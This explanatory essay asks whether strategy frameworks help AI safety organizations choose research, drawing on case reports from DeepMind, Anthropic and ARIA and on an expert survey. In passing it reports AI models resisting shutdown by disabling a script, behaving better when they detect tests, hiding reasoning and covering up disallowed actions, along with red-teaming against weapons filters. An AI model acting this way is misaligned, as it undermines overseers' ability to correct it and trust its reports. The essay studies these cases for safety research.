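# Do structured strategy frameworks help AI safety organizations choose what to work on?

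## What safety organizations have to choose, and what would count as improvement

A strategy framework is an explicit, repeatable procedure for setting goals, comparing options or allocating effort, such as a scoring table or a scenario exercise. Businesses, charities and public agencies use them widely. Some AI safety organizations, which work to reduce the harm that advanced AI systems could do, use them too. These organizations are unusual in that they must choose research while the technology changes within months, and they cannot observe the value of most of the work they choose. Whether frameworks help them depends on the kinds of choices they face and on what would count as a better choice.

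### The organizations and their choices

The field consists mainly of nonprofits, safety teams inside AI companies, government institutes and funders. METR, a nonprofit, measures the abilities of AI systems and the resulting risks. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes three streams of work: capabilities, monitoring AI behavior and risk assessment. Companies often spread safety work over many teams. In its review of technical safety research for the year to November 2025, Arb Research listed separate OpenAI teams for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), preparedness and model policy, among others. It found no public alignment agenda at the company.

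The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. In choosing research areas, AISI favors risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government-backed body is best able to deliver. *Our Research Agenda* lists these factors but gives no weights or rule for combining them, so an outsider could not use it to rank two candidate projects. AISI also withholds part of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive.

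Funders make the same kind of choice indirectly, by deciding which work to support. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out the philanthropic funder's research questions for the year, but also invites proposals that fit the underlying aims without exactly matching a question. A funder's priorities can weigh heavily on a nonprofit. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant, and names Coefficient Giving as its funder. Funders also face uncertainty. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, starts with the chance that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several major safety funders have much of their wealth tied to AI.

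Suppose a nonprofit has twelve researchers, a fixed computing budget and money for two years. Its staff have proposed three research agendas, which are connected sets of questions and methods that a team pursues over months or years. Some want to do long-run theory, a mathematical account of when training produces a system with goals its developers did not intend. This could take a decade and could fail. Others want to build monitoring tools, software that reads an AI agent's actions and flags suspicious ones for a human. Companies could install a first version within six months. The rest want to build evaluation infrastructure, shared test environments in which any company or government could measure dangerous abilities. The nonprofit can staff one agenda properly and give a second minimal staff. Prioritization is deciding which work gets people, money and computing power first, and which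 gets none.

Published agendas give the team limited help with this. AISI's Alignment Project lists its priority areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and AISI warns readers not to treat the amount of detail on a subfield as a sign of its importance. Readers still have to rank these worthwhile questions themselves.

### Why the choice is hard

Results arrive late. The theorists may not know for years whether their approach was sound, and by then the nonprofit will have spent its money. The people building the monitor would learn fairly soon whether companies install it, but only much later, if ever, whether it stopped anything.

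Organizations also can't see the disasters they prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in any given year and that the monitoring tool would cut this to 1%. Halving the risk would be an enormous success, yet it would raise the chance of ten years without a catastrophe only from about 82% (0.98^10) to about 90% (0.99^10). A quiet decade is likely either way, so someone who lived through one would learn very little about whether the tool worked.

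People who know the field well disagree about premises the ranking depends on. In *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a dispute between safety advocates who want to convince developers to stop advancing AI capabilities and those who want the developers they consider most responsible to stay in the lead. The invented nonprofit cannot easily avoid this dispute, because two colleagues who agree on every technical fact could still rank the proposals differently depending on which side they take. Tests that document dangerous abilities might matter most to someone arguing for a halt, while a monitor might matter most to a careful developer who intends to continue.

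Researchers call this kind of situation deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the models that describe how the main forces in a system relate, the probabilities of key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. An insurer that prices car accidents faces milder uncertainty because it has long records of how often accidents happen and what they cost. The invented team faces all three problems. It does not know whether dangerous behavior in future systems would show up in the actions a monitor reads. Its members cannot agree on the probability that the theory will succeed, and they may differ on how much a slightly lower chance of catastrophe is worth compared with a large drop in everyday misuse.

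*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), a proposal for AI assistants that support decisions of this kind, adds that the actions are hard to reverse. For example, a nonprofit that hires six mathematicians cannot retrain them as software engineers by the following spring.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, AISI judges that protective measures are falling further behind what AI systems can do. For the invented team, this counts against both the monitor and the theory. A monitor that suits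 this year's agents may not suit next year's, and a theory that needs ten years may arrive after the systems it was supposed to make safe.

### Five families of frameworks

Frameworks address different parts of this difficulty. They fall into five families:

- Planning processes take a whole organization through an analysis of its situation, a set of goals and a written plan. Strategic planning of this sort usually draws on several other frameworks along the way.
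- Scoring methods have people rate each option on fixed criteria and then combine the ratings. Importance and tractability scoring rates how much success would matter and how achievable it is; some versions add neglectedness, meaning how little others are doing.
- Theories of change are written chains of steps by which an activity should lead to the final goal. For the monitor, the chain might run from a working prototype to adoption by a company, then to an alert that a human reads in time, and finally to a harmful action that does not happen.
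- Scenario and robustness methods compare options across several possible futures, without betting on a single forecast. Some of them look for an option with low regret, which is the gap between what an option yields in a scenario and what the best option would have yielded there.
- Rules for stopping or revisiting work fix in advance when an organization will think again. A rule may set a review date, or it may name a trigger, an observation that obliges the organization to reconsider or change its plan.

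The boundaries are loose, and safety organizations also borrow related tools from engineering. AISI says its autonomous systems team maps risks with fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team also uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how accidents could arise from the way the parts of a system control one another. AISI borrowed both methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

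AISI's alignment team uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The team sketches a safety case for a promising research agenda and looks for gaps in it. AISI expects that researchers can restate many of these gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science. The exercise resembles building a theory of change by starting from the goal and identifying the missing steps.

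*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* describes something closer to a stopping rule. Its proposed assistant would mark each premise behind a decision as draft, contested, committed or rejected. It would block a consequential action while any essential premise was uncommitted. In the invented nonprofit, the assistant might delay hiring the mathematicians until the staff had decided whether they expected to have ten years.

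### A ladder of possible benefits

An organization can adopt any of these tools without choosing better. It helps to separate five possible benefits, each of which depends partly on the ones before it.

| Benefit | What it might look like in the invented nonprofit | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| People use the tool | The staff fill in a scoring table and discuss it | Yes, from documents, meetings and interviews |
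| Decisions change | Theory gets four researchers instead of eight | In part: the new allocation is visible, but the one the team would otherwise have made is not |
| Decision quality rises | The staff weigh an option or a piece of evidence that they would have missed | In part, if a written record of the reasoning exists |
| Projects do better | Companies adopt the monitor and it catches planted attacks | In part, through substitute measures and after a delay |
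| Risk falls | A catastrophe becomes less likely | Hardly ever, for the work of one organization |

Any step between using a framework and getting better results can fail. The staff might fill in the scoring table after they have made up their minds, in which case they use the framework but it changes nothing. Or they might follow the scores and move four people off theory when theory was the better choice.

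Decision quality is how well a choice used the information and options available at the time. People tend to confuse it with success. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by asking 20 students to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. In one version he recovers and in the other he dies. The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the quality of the decision was the same. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, also found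 that outcomes affect how people judge decisions.

Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate ways to use outcomes as evidence about decisions. If a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is some reason to suspect that the decision maker ignored a visible danger. People can also learn the odds from the outcomes of many similar decisions. A safety organization rarely has that many to learn from, because it may choose a main research agenda only a few times, each time with different models and different rivals for funding.

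*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* concludes that in such conditions people have to judge a decision in advance, by the premises and standards that justify it. For the invented nonprofit, that would mean reviewing a record of the options the staff considered, the evidence they had and what they thought would change their minds. This becomes circular if the judges use a checklist that matches the steps of a framework, because a team that has learned the framework will score well whether or not it chooses better work.

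Project results avoid that problem, but nobody can measure the final goal, so organizations measure more immediate results instead. The research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, which works through other organizations, reports mainly what it produced and the immediate effects, because its ultimate impact is hard to measure. AI researchers often use a proxy task, which they can measure, and treat success on it as evidence of progress toward a goal they cannot measure directly. The monitor's record against planted attacks is a similar proxy, informative only to the extent that real attacks resemble the planted ones.

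### What different kinds of study can show

Suppose the nonprofit adopts a scoring table, moves most of its people to monitoring, and a year later has a tool that three companies use. A published account of this would be a case report. It can show what changed, in what order, and what the staff believed their reasons were. It may also suggest how the table worked, for example by bringing a neglected option into the discussion. It cannot show what the staff would have done without the table, since they may already have been drifting toward monitoring. Organizations also choose which of their stories to publish, and successes are more pleasant to write about than failures.

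In a correlational study, researchers check whether two things, such as formal planning and good performance, tend to occur together across many organizations. If they do, planning may have improved performance, successful organizations may have more time to plan, or capable managers may both plan more and run better projects. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as size. Surveys are also prone to common-source bias. When the same manager reports how carefully the organization plans and how well it is doing, a cheerful manager will rate both highly, and the correlation will look stronger than it is.

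In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get the framework. With enough participants, capable managers, rich funders and good ideas end up spread about evenly across the two groups. If the groups later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the assignment caused the difference. Trials are therefore the strongest of the three designs for establishing cause, but they cover only the outcomes and period that the researchers measured. Some participants may also attend the training and then ignore it, so the effect of offering a framework can be smaller than the effect of using it.

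A well-designed trial with start-up companies can establish what a framework does for start-ups, but the results may not apply to AI safety organizations. Start-up founders may discover within months that nobody wants their product, whereas the invented theorists have no equivalent of a customer. No known study has randomly assigned AI safety organizations to use a strategy framework or go without one, and the evidence closest to their situation is largely safety teams' written accounts of themselves.

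## How safety teams say they changed direction

Between November 2025 and December 2026, two company research teams and a government funder publicly explained why they had changed direction, and Anthropic logged its changes to a list of dated safety goals. All four accounts are case reports by the organizations themselves. They describe the old plan, the reasons for changing it and, in varying detail, the procedure followed.

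### Google DeepMind: from full explanation to proxy tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks, the systems behind current AI, produce their answers internally. Google DeepMind's team in this field used to aim for almost complete reverse-engineering, which means working out the procedures a network learned in training. This might let researchers check that a model was not planning to deceive anyone.

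In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had moved away from this aim over the previous year. They now look for problems they consider essential to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They changed direction partly because models have become more interesting to study. For example, some now behave differently when they detect a test, which earlier models hardly did. The ambitious work had also achieved less than the team hoped.

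Much of that disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which the team studied for much of 2024. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each list from a few components in a large dictionary, and researchers hoped each component would match an idea a person could recognize. The team scored its autoencoders by how closely they rebuilt the activations with a given number of components. A perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but it was unrealistic. The scores did improve, but the team could not tell what the smaller errors let researchers do that they couldn't do before.

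Nanda and colleagues call this a significant tactical error and think they would have progressed much faster with better measures. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, Nanda says he did not learn much in the first half of 2024.

The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from their components would handle unfamiliar data better than a standard detector, but this was largely false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They did well when researchers did not know in advance what to look for. For instance, they revealed that a model has an internal signal for whether it knows facts about a particular person or place. The team then cut back its autoencoder research because the technique did not seem useful enough to justify the field's effort on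 it.

The procedure that came out of this experience starts from a theory of change. Researchers pick one problem on that chain of steps as their "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI. Usually they cannot work on the North Star directly, because it concerns future models. So they choose a proxy task that they can attempt on a model that already exists. One of the team's worked examples runs as follows:

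1. Theory of change: developers need to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are.
2. North Star: stop models from acting differently when someone is testing them.
3. Proxy task: find a current model that acts differently under test, and suppress the behavior.

A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had moved toward the North Star. Reconstruction error fails this check because the team could not identify a North Star that it tracked.

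The team applies the same thinking when choosing projects, using what Nanda describes as a series of filters. It lists everything it could do to help AGI go well, then keeps only the options that are essential to that outcome, that interpretability researchers are especially well placed to pursue, and that they can test on today's models. This resembles importance and tractability scoring, except that options pass or fail instead of receiving a total score. In practice, the team uses the filters only occasionally to choose promising areas, then looks for projects within them.

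When a project begins with curiosity and has no proxy task, the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks. Nanda and colleagues recommend extending it at most once. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task that would show their findings are real, preferably with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they move on or try another approach to the same problem. Because the researchers may think of the proxy task after seeing their results, this test is easier to pass than a prediction made beforehand.

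Eight team members signed the announcement. They describe forming their views over years of conversation, and mention no vote or decisive meeting. They credit Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's wider AGI safety team, with being right about many of these points well before they were.

They also say that the new approach has already proved more promising, and they give examples. In one project the team investigated why the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers started with the easiest method, reading the model's written reasoning, and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once they told it that shutdown did, it always complied. In another project the team read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, and found the work much less productive before they had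 a North Star in mind. This is the closest the account comes to a before-and-after comparison, and it rests on the team's impression of one project.

Nanda and colleagues lead with an example from a different company, Anthropic. Its tests had found no misaligned behavior in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test with those on a prompt that suggested real use. When the team subtracted the difference while the model ran, misaligned behavior appeared at a rate of roughly 8%.

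This work fits the three levels well, but Lindsey's team did not arrive at it by following them. It began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful earlier. The DeepMind team attributes his group's success to early access to new models and very good judgment about which leads to pursue, and doubts that many readers have the same advantages. They may be right, but the project is still better evidence for checking results against a real task than for using a procedure to choose the project.

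### Anthropic: work that matters within 18 months

A year later, Lindsey's own team announced a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had mainly pursued the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, they had shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

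Most of the reasons concern what the rest of the company needs. Safety staff can often catch a problem by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Lindsey adds that it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

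The clearest selection rule here is the time horizon, which is easy to apply and explain. The invented nonprofit from the previous section could use it to accept the monitoring tool and reject the ten-year theory without a scoring table. But choosing a horizon depends on a forecast. Ruling out work that won't be useful for five years makes sense if the important decisions will come sooner, or if better AI will make the same research much easier by then. Someone who doubts both should choose a longer horizon, and the rule provides no basis for that choice. Anthropic's team has not applied the rule strictly, since it still does some basic science on how models think and how their training generalizes.

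Lindsey announced the shift a year after it began, so he could report some results. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. For one such tool, which Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder, it trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text.

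Both teams concluded that ambitious reverse-engineering was the wrong priority, but not fully independently. DeepMind's researchers built their argument partly on the work of Lindsey's team and discussed their approach with him. Both teams also faced the same rapid progress in AI. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it without talking to each other.

### ARIA: an option that nobody had listed

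The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, was developing mathematical tools for proving that systems are safe. It also planned to fund a dedicated team to build specialized AI that could use those tools, and had opened a competition for the funding.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains why the competition never finished. Over the previous 12 months, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He was reacting to this trend across four or five models, and METR's measurements showed the same thing. He now expected many of the abilities the dedicated team would have developed to arrive soon anyway, so paying for them looked much less worthwhile.

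With applications about to close, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that they could abandon the process so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

Dalrymple therefore already had enough reason to stop. He believed that the competition would probably produce no winner and that even a winner would add little, so finishing it would mostly waste applicants' and reviewers' time. But he didn't have stopping immediately on his list of options. He was choosing among the teams that might apply, with the possibility of rejecting them all at the end.

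A scoring table might not have helped him. It would have ranked the applicants, perhaps with a minimum score, and the competition would have continued while he filled it in. A framework would have helped only if it had made him list termination as an option, meaning stopping a project early because it no longer looks worthwhile. That is a very small part of a framework, and in this case a colleague suggested it in conversation. A later section covers randomized trials with start-ups that tested whether training makes people readier to stop or pivot.

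ARIA also made it easy to act on the question. Dalrymple says the agency supports programme directors in changing course before they have complete information, and he needed only one call to get approval. In an organization with several layers of sign-off, the same question might not have led to any change.

Choosing a replacement took longer than stopping. The programme kept its overall vision and focused on the mathematical tools, extending them from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with mathematically verified software that would protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. He chose this area partly because feedback comes much faster in information technology. When ARIA published the interview, the firewall was still a hypothesis and the new direction had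 no results yet.

### Anthropic's roadmap: goals with dates

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets out goals in advance, whereas the other three accounts explain a decision after it was made. The roadmap gives target dates and often states how confident the company is of meeting them. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function" that gets many departments to cooperate. The roadmap is therefore mainly a tool for finishing work the company has already chosen. The public version, which omits some sensitive material, gives reasons for each goal but does not compare the goals with ones that Anthropic turned down.

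By 19 October 2026 five goals had left the roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to them.

| Goal | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
| "Moonshot" security research | 1 April 2026 to choose projects; 15 May and 30 September for results | Two projects chosen by 2 April; the May date moved to 30 September; both "broadly achieved" |
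| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July; retired on 19 October |
| Automated red-teaming that matches human attackers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic counts four goals as completed and one as retired. It changed two of the five along the way, the moonshot research and the Constitution goal. The archive has no category for missed goals, so the number missed depends on how strictly one counts. The Constitution goal is the clearest miss, since Anthropic retired it after its target date and says one part of the work was less extensive than intended. The moonshot research missed its original May date, which Anthropic postponed ten days beforehand, and the finished version largely left out the planned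 physical security controls. The policy goal may have been a week late. Five other goals remained open, the earliest due on 15 December 2026.

The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outside participants to find ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In February it set out to build an internal method at least as good as all those participants combined, and said it was moderately confident of succeeding. It then compared its automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September, on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

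This is better evidence than any of the other accounts provide, because Anthropic published the test before it knew the result. However, the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison used filters only for biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the outcome itself. An outsider can still check roughly how well the October result matches the February goal.

Meeting a goal almost three months early does not show that it was the right goal. Anthropic might have set a goal that was too easy, or AI might have improved enough to make the task easier than expected. The same staff might also have reduced risk more by working on something else.

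One part of the Constitution goal required Anthropic to check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. The company did this and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped doing the check routinely. It has retired the whole goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. For now, its only alignment promise with a date is to keep the public Constitution current. The roadmap did help in one way, because the check it required produced evidence that one of its items added little.

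The moonshot research suggests the opposite. In May, after initial discussions, Anthropic was skeptical that networks cut off from outside connections would be feasible within one or two years. It moved staff to security work that it thought would bring more benefit sooner, but kept the study on the list with a later date. By October, the company had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. The May and October statements may not cover exactly the same systems, but they suggest that a written goal can keep an idea under consideration long enough for someone to test it, when it might otherwise have been dropped on first impression.

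Anthropic can easily change the goals in its roadmap, which limits how far they bind it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that they are public goals, not commitments, and guesses that Anthropic keeps them outside its main safety policy because it updates them often. Anthropic says only that it will try not to weaken goals on the grounds that it cannot meet them. The roadmap also contains something close to a trigger. If Anthropic finds that its models could significantly help expert-backed teams make far deadlier chemical or biological weapons, it will extend its current protections to more uses of AI. Anthropic set this threshold by judgment, but analysts can sometimes compute triggers from a model, as a later section explains.

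### Do theories of change deter basic science?

In the comments on DeepMind's announcement, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised an objection that applies to much strategic planning in research. He argued that focusing on theories of change, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He also gave what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to find a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs beforehand. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their work would change the world before they had invented their theories.

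Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches, so anyone who thinks they could succeed in AI safety should generally favor them. He also wanted Ngo to acknowledge that many people believe partial measures can reduce the risk substantially, even without a deep theory of intelligence.

The disagreement narrowed as the exchange went on. Shah argued that tools such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of that ahead of time. Ngo then said that the term "marginalist" had combined two complaints, one about work that helps mainly by persuading politicians and the other about engineering that takes the place of science. He wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it worked, would let people know that in advance. He accepted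 that engineering might reduce risk, but thought this would depend on luck and such work could easily do harm. Shah agreed that any single group of researchers might make things worse, but still expected engineering as a whole to help a good deal.

Neither Ngo nor Shah offered data. Ngo's examples are two of the most successful scientists in history, and the many people who followed their curiosity without success are harder to name. Shah's claim is about how most progress happens, but a few breakthroughs could account for most of the benefit of research. In that case, Ngo could be right about what to fund even if nearly all progress is incremental.

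The DeepMind team expected this objection and thinks it might be true. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but they accept that part of the field should do it. Their argument is about what the next researcher should work on. They expect basic science to attract more people than it should, because researchers enjoy it, and they think people more often persist too long with a failing idea than give up too soon. They also allow longer time limits where feedback is slow, as in designing new kinds of network.

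The filters are the practical difficulty for an organization that copies the procedure. The invented nonprofit's theorists could not test a ten-year mathematical project on today's models, so their proposal would be eliminated before anyone compared it with the other two. The staff might be happy with that result, but they would have reached it by choosing the framework, without arguing about the theory. An organization that wants some long-term research would have to set aside money for it before applying the filters.

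### When the proxy becomes the target

Another objection is that people who aim at a proxy task will get better at the task and lose sight of the goal. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people try to maximize it. Nanda and colleagues raise the problem themselves, using the example of a lie detector that recognizes only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would score very well on a test full of admissions but miss a model that deceived people carefully.

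The team's own reconstruction scores in 2024 were also proxies, and the team spent months improving them before asking what they were evidence of. Another proxy comes from an experiment the team admires, in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. The second group had training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so a clever search could succeed with little insight into the model. The team doubts that such a search would work on a real hidden goal.

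Lindsey is wary of objective tasks for a similar reason. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, a researcher trying to raise the rate of misaligned behavior could have done so with a change that simply made the model behave worse. The result was informative because the researchers were trying to suppress test awareness, not to change the misalignment rate. Many of the changes they tried stopped the model from mentioning tests without affecting what it did, so success on this obvious proxy was not enough.

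Proxies can also change what an entire field works on. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability methods have drawbacks that the simpler methods they compete with do not. It says the research that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. The critic adds that tools that turn a model's activity into text can fail on both counts, since they may invent thoughts the model never had and nobody can trace which activity led to which words. Ngo similarly worried that an aim such as stopping models from acting differently when tested could drift into collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

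The DeepMind team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy and the North Star could diverge, to test on different kinds of data, and to replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, and more than the team did in early 2024, but it still relies on the judgment of people who have spent months on the task and would like it to matter. The invented nonprofit could reduce that problem by asking someone outside the monitoring team to design the planted attacks and change them regularly.

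### Limits of the published accounts

The teams had reasons to present their decisions favorably in these accounts. Nanda and colleagues wanted other researchers to adopt their new approach, and ARIA was explaining a cancelled competition to the public. Both were frank about mistakes, which makes their accounts more believable, but they chose which mistakes to describe. The DeepMind team says several of its example projects are stylized versions of what happened.

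They also wrote with hindsight. Sparse autoencoders look like a poor use of 2024 partly because the team now knows how they turned out, and Baron and Hershey's experiment with the bypass operation shows how easily knowing the outcome affects people's judgment of a decision. At the time, it was possible that the technique would make many other problems in the field far easier. But a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability commented on the announcement that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. A record from early 2024 of the options the team considered and the results it expected would help settle whether the choice was careless or unlucky. Anthropic's roadmap is the only thing like this that any of the three organizations has published.

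No account includes a comparison group, so the closest substitute is comparing the two interpretability teams. DeepMind's researchers adopted an explicit procedure built around proxy tasks after their trouble with sparse autoencoders, while Lindsey's team preferred to explore first and check later. Both moved from seeking complete explanations toward working on immediate safety problems, so the comparison does not favor using a framework. Better models and slow progress on the old agenda could have caused this shift with or without a procedure.

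Other teams may have used the same tools without changing direction, or considered a change and wrongly rejected it, but they would have had little reason to write about it. The critic who called DeepMind's outcome foreseeable also thanked Nanda for publishing, because most people change direction quietly. ARIA's account exists only because the chief technology officer asked a question in time. Otherwise, the competition would probably have ended without a winner, and nobody would have known that an option was missing.

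## Expert rankings and shared agendas in AI safety

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers chose their new direction largely by talking to one another. Since 2025, other groups have tried to pool opinions from across the field. Some asked specialists to score research areas or risks, then ranked them by score. Others drafted a common agenda and revised it until a large group could accept it. The invented nonprofit could compare its three proposals with either a ranking or a shared agenda.

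### Scoring 105 research areas

The broadest of these rankings comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. The team, based partly at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted to know which technical research would reduce risk most for each extra dollar. It worked in four steps:

1. The team divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories, starting from a published review of open problems and revising the list with about 15 experts.
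2. It invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of papers that were good examples of work in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded.
3. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The statement on importance was that solving an area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.
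4. The team averaged the ratings for each area and multiplied the two averages. It called the result "promise", which can reach 25.

These areas came out on top:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
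| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

On this list, the nonprofit's monitoring tool and evaluation infrastructure look like good choices. One of the closest matches to its theory project, the theoretical foundations of deep learning, ranked 68th of 76 areas, with a promise score of 8.89. The two-year limit counts against any project that needs a decade, but the raters also scored this area only 2.67 for importance, a question that had no time limit.

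O'Brien and colleagues also drew attention to areas that seemed important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. Their summary counts eight:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
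| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Security of model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The full results include a ninth area, iterated distillation and amplification, which uses weaker AI systems to train stronger ones. The summary calls these areas "not tractable", which is too strong, because a rating of 3 means "neutral" and only two of the nine averaged below 3. The team suggests larger programs lasting two to five years for the security work on this list, so a funder with $100 million could reasonably rank the whole field differently from one with $10 million.

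### How much a few ratings can support

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five for each area. The team dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. This removed every area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. Their absence from the ranking is a result of who replied and is not evidence about their value.

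The remaining areas had between 3 and 16 raters, and six of the top ten had only three or four. The top-ranked area's perfect 5.00 for importance came from three people. If one of them had answered "neutral", the area would have scored about 18.4 and come sixth. The top of such a noisy ranking tends to look better than it is, as a later section explains.

Experts agreed about some areas far more than others. O'Brien and colleagues published the spread of ratings for fifteen areas. The 16 ratings for finding hidden abilities were typically about half a point from their average. Ratings for building verifiable AI architectures were typically about 1.7 points from theirs, close to the 2 points that an even split between 1 and 5 would produce. That area, which includes ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, came 45th, but its middling score is an average of strong support and strong opposition. A funder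 that wanted to make unusual bets might find the disagreement more useful than the average.

The second-widest disagreement was over feature and circuit analysis, the part of interpretability that includes sparse autoencoders. It ranked 60th, while validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th with little disagreement. DeepMind's team moved toward the higher-ranked work during 2025. Other interpretability teams could have taken an early hint from the survey, although only seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis.

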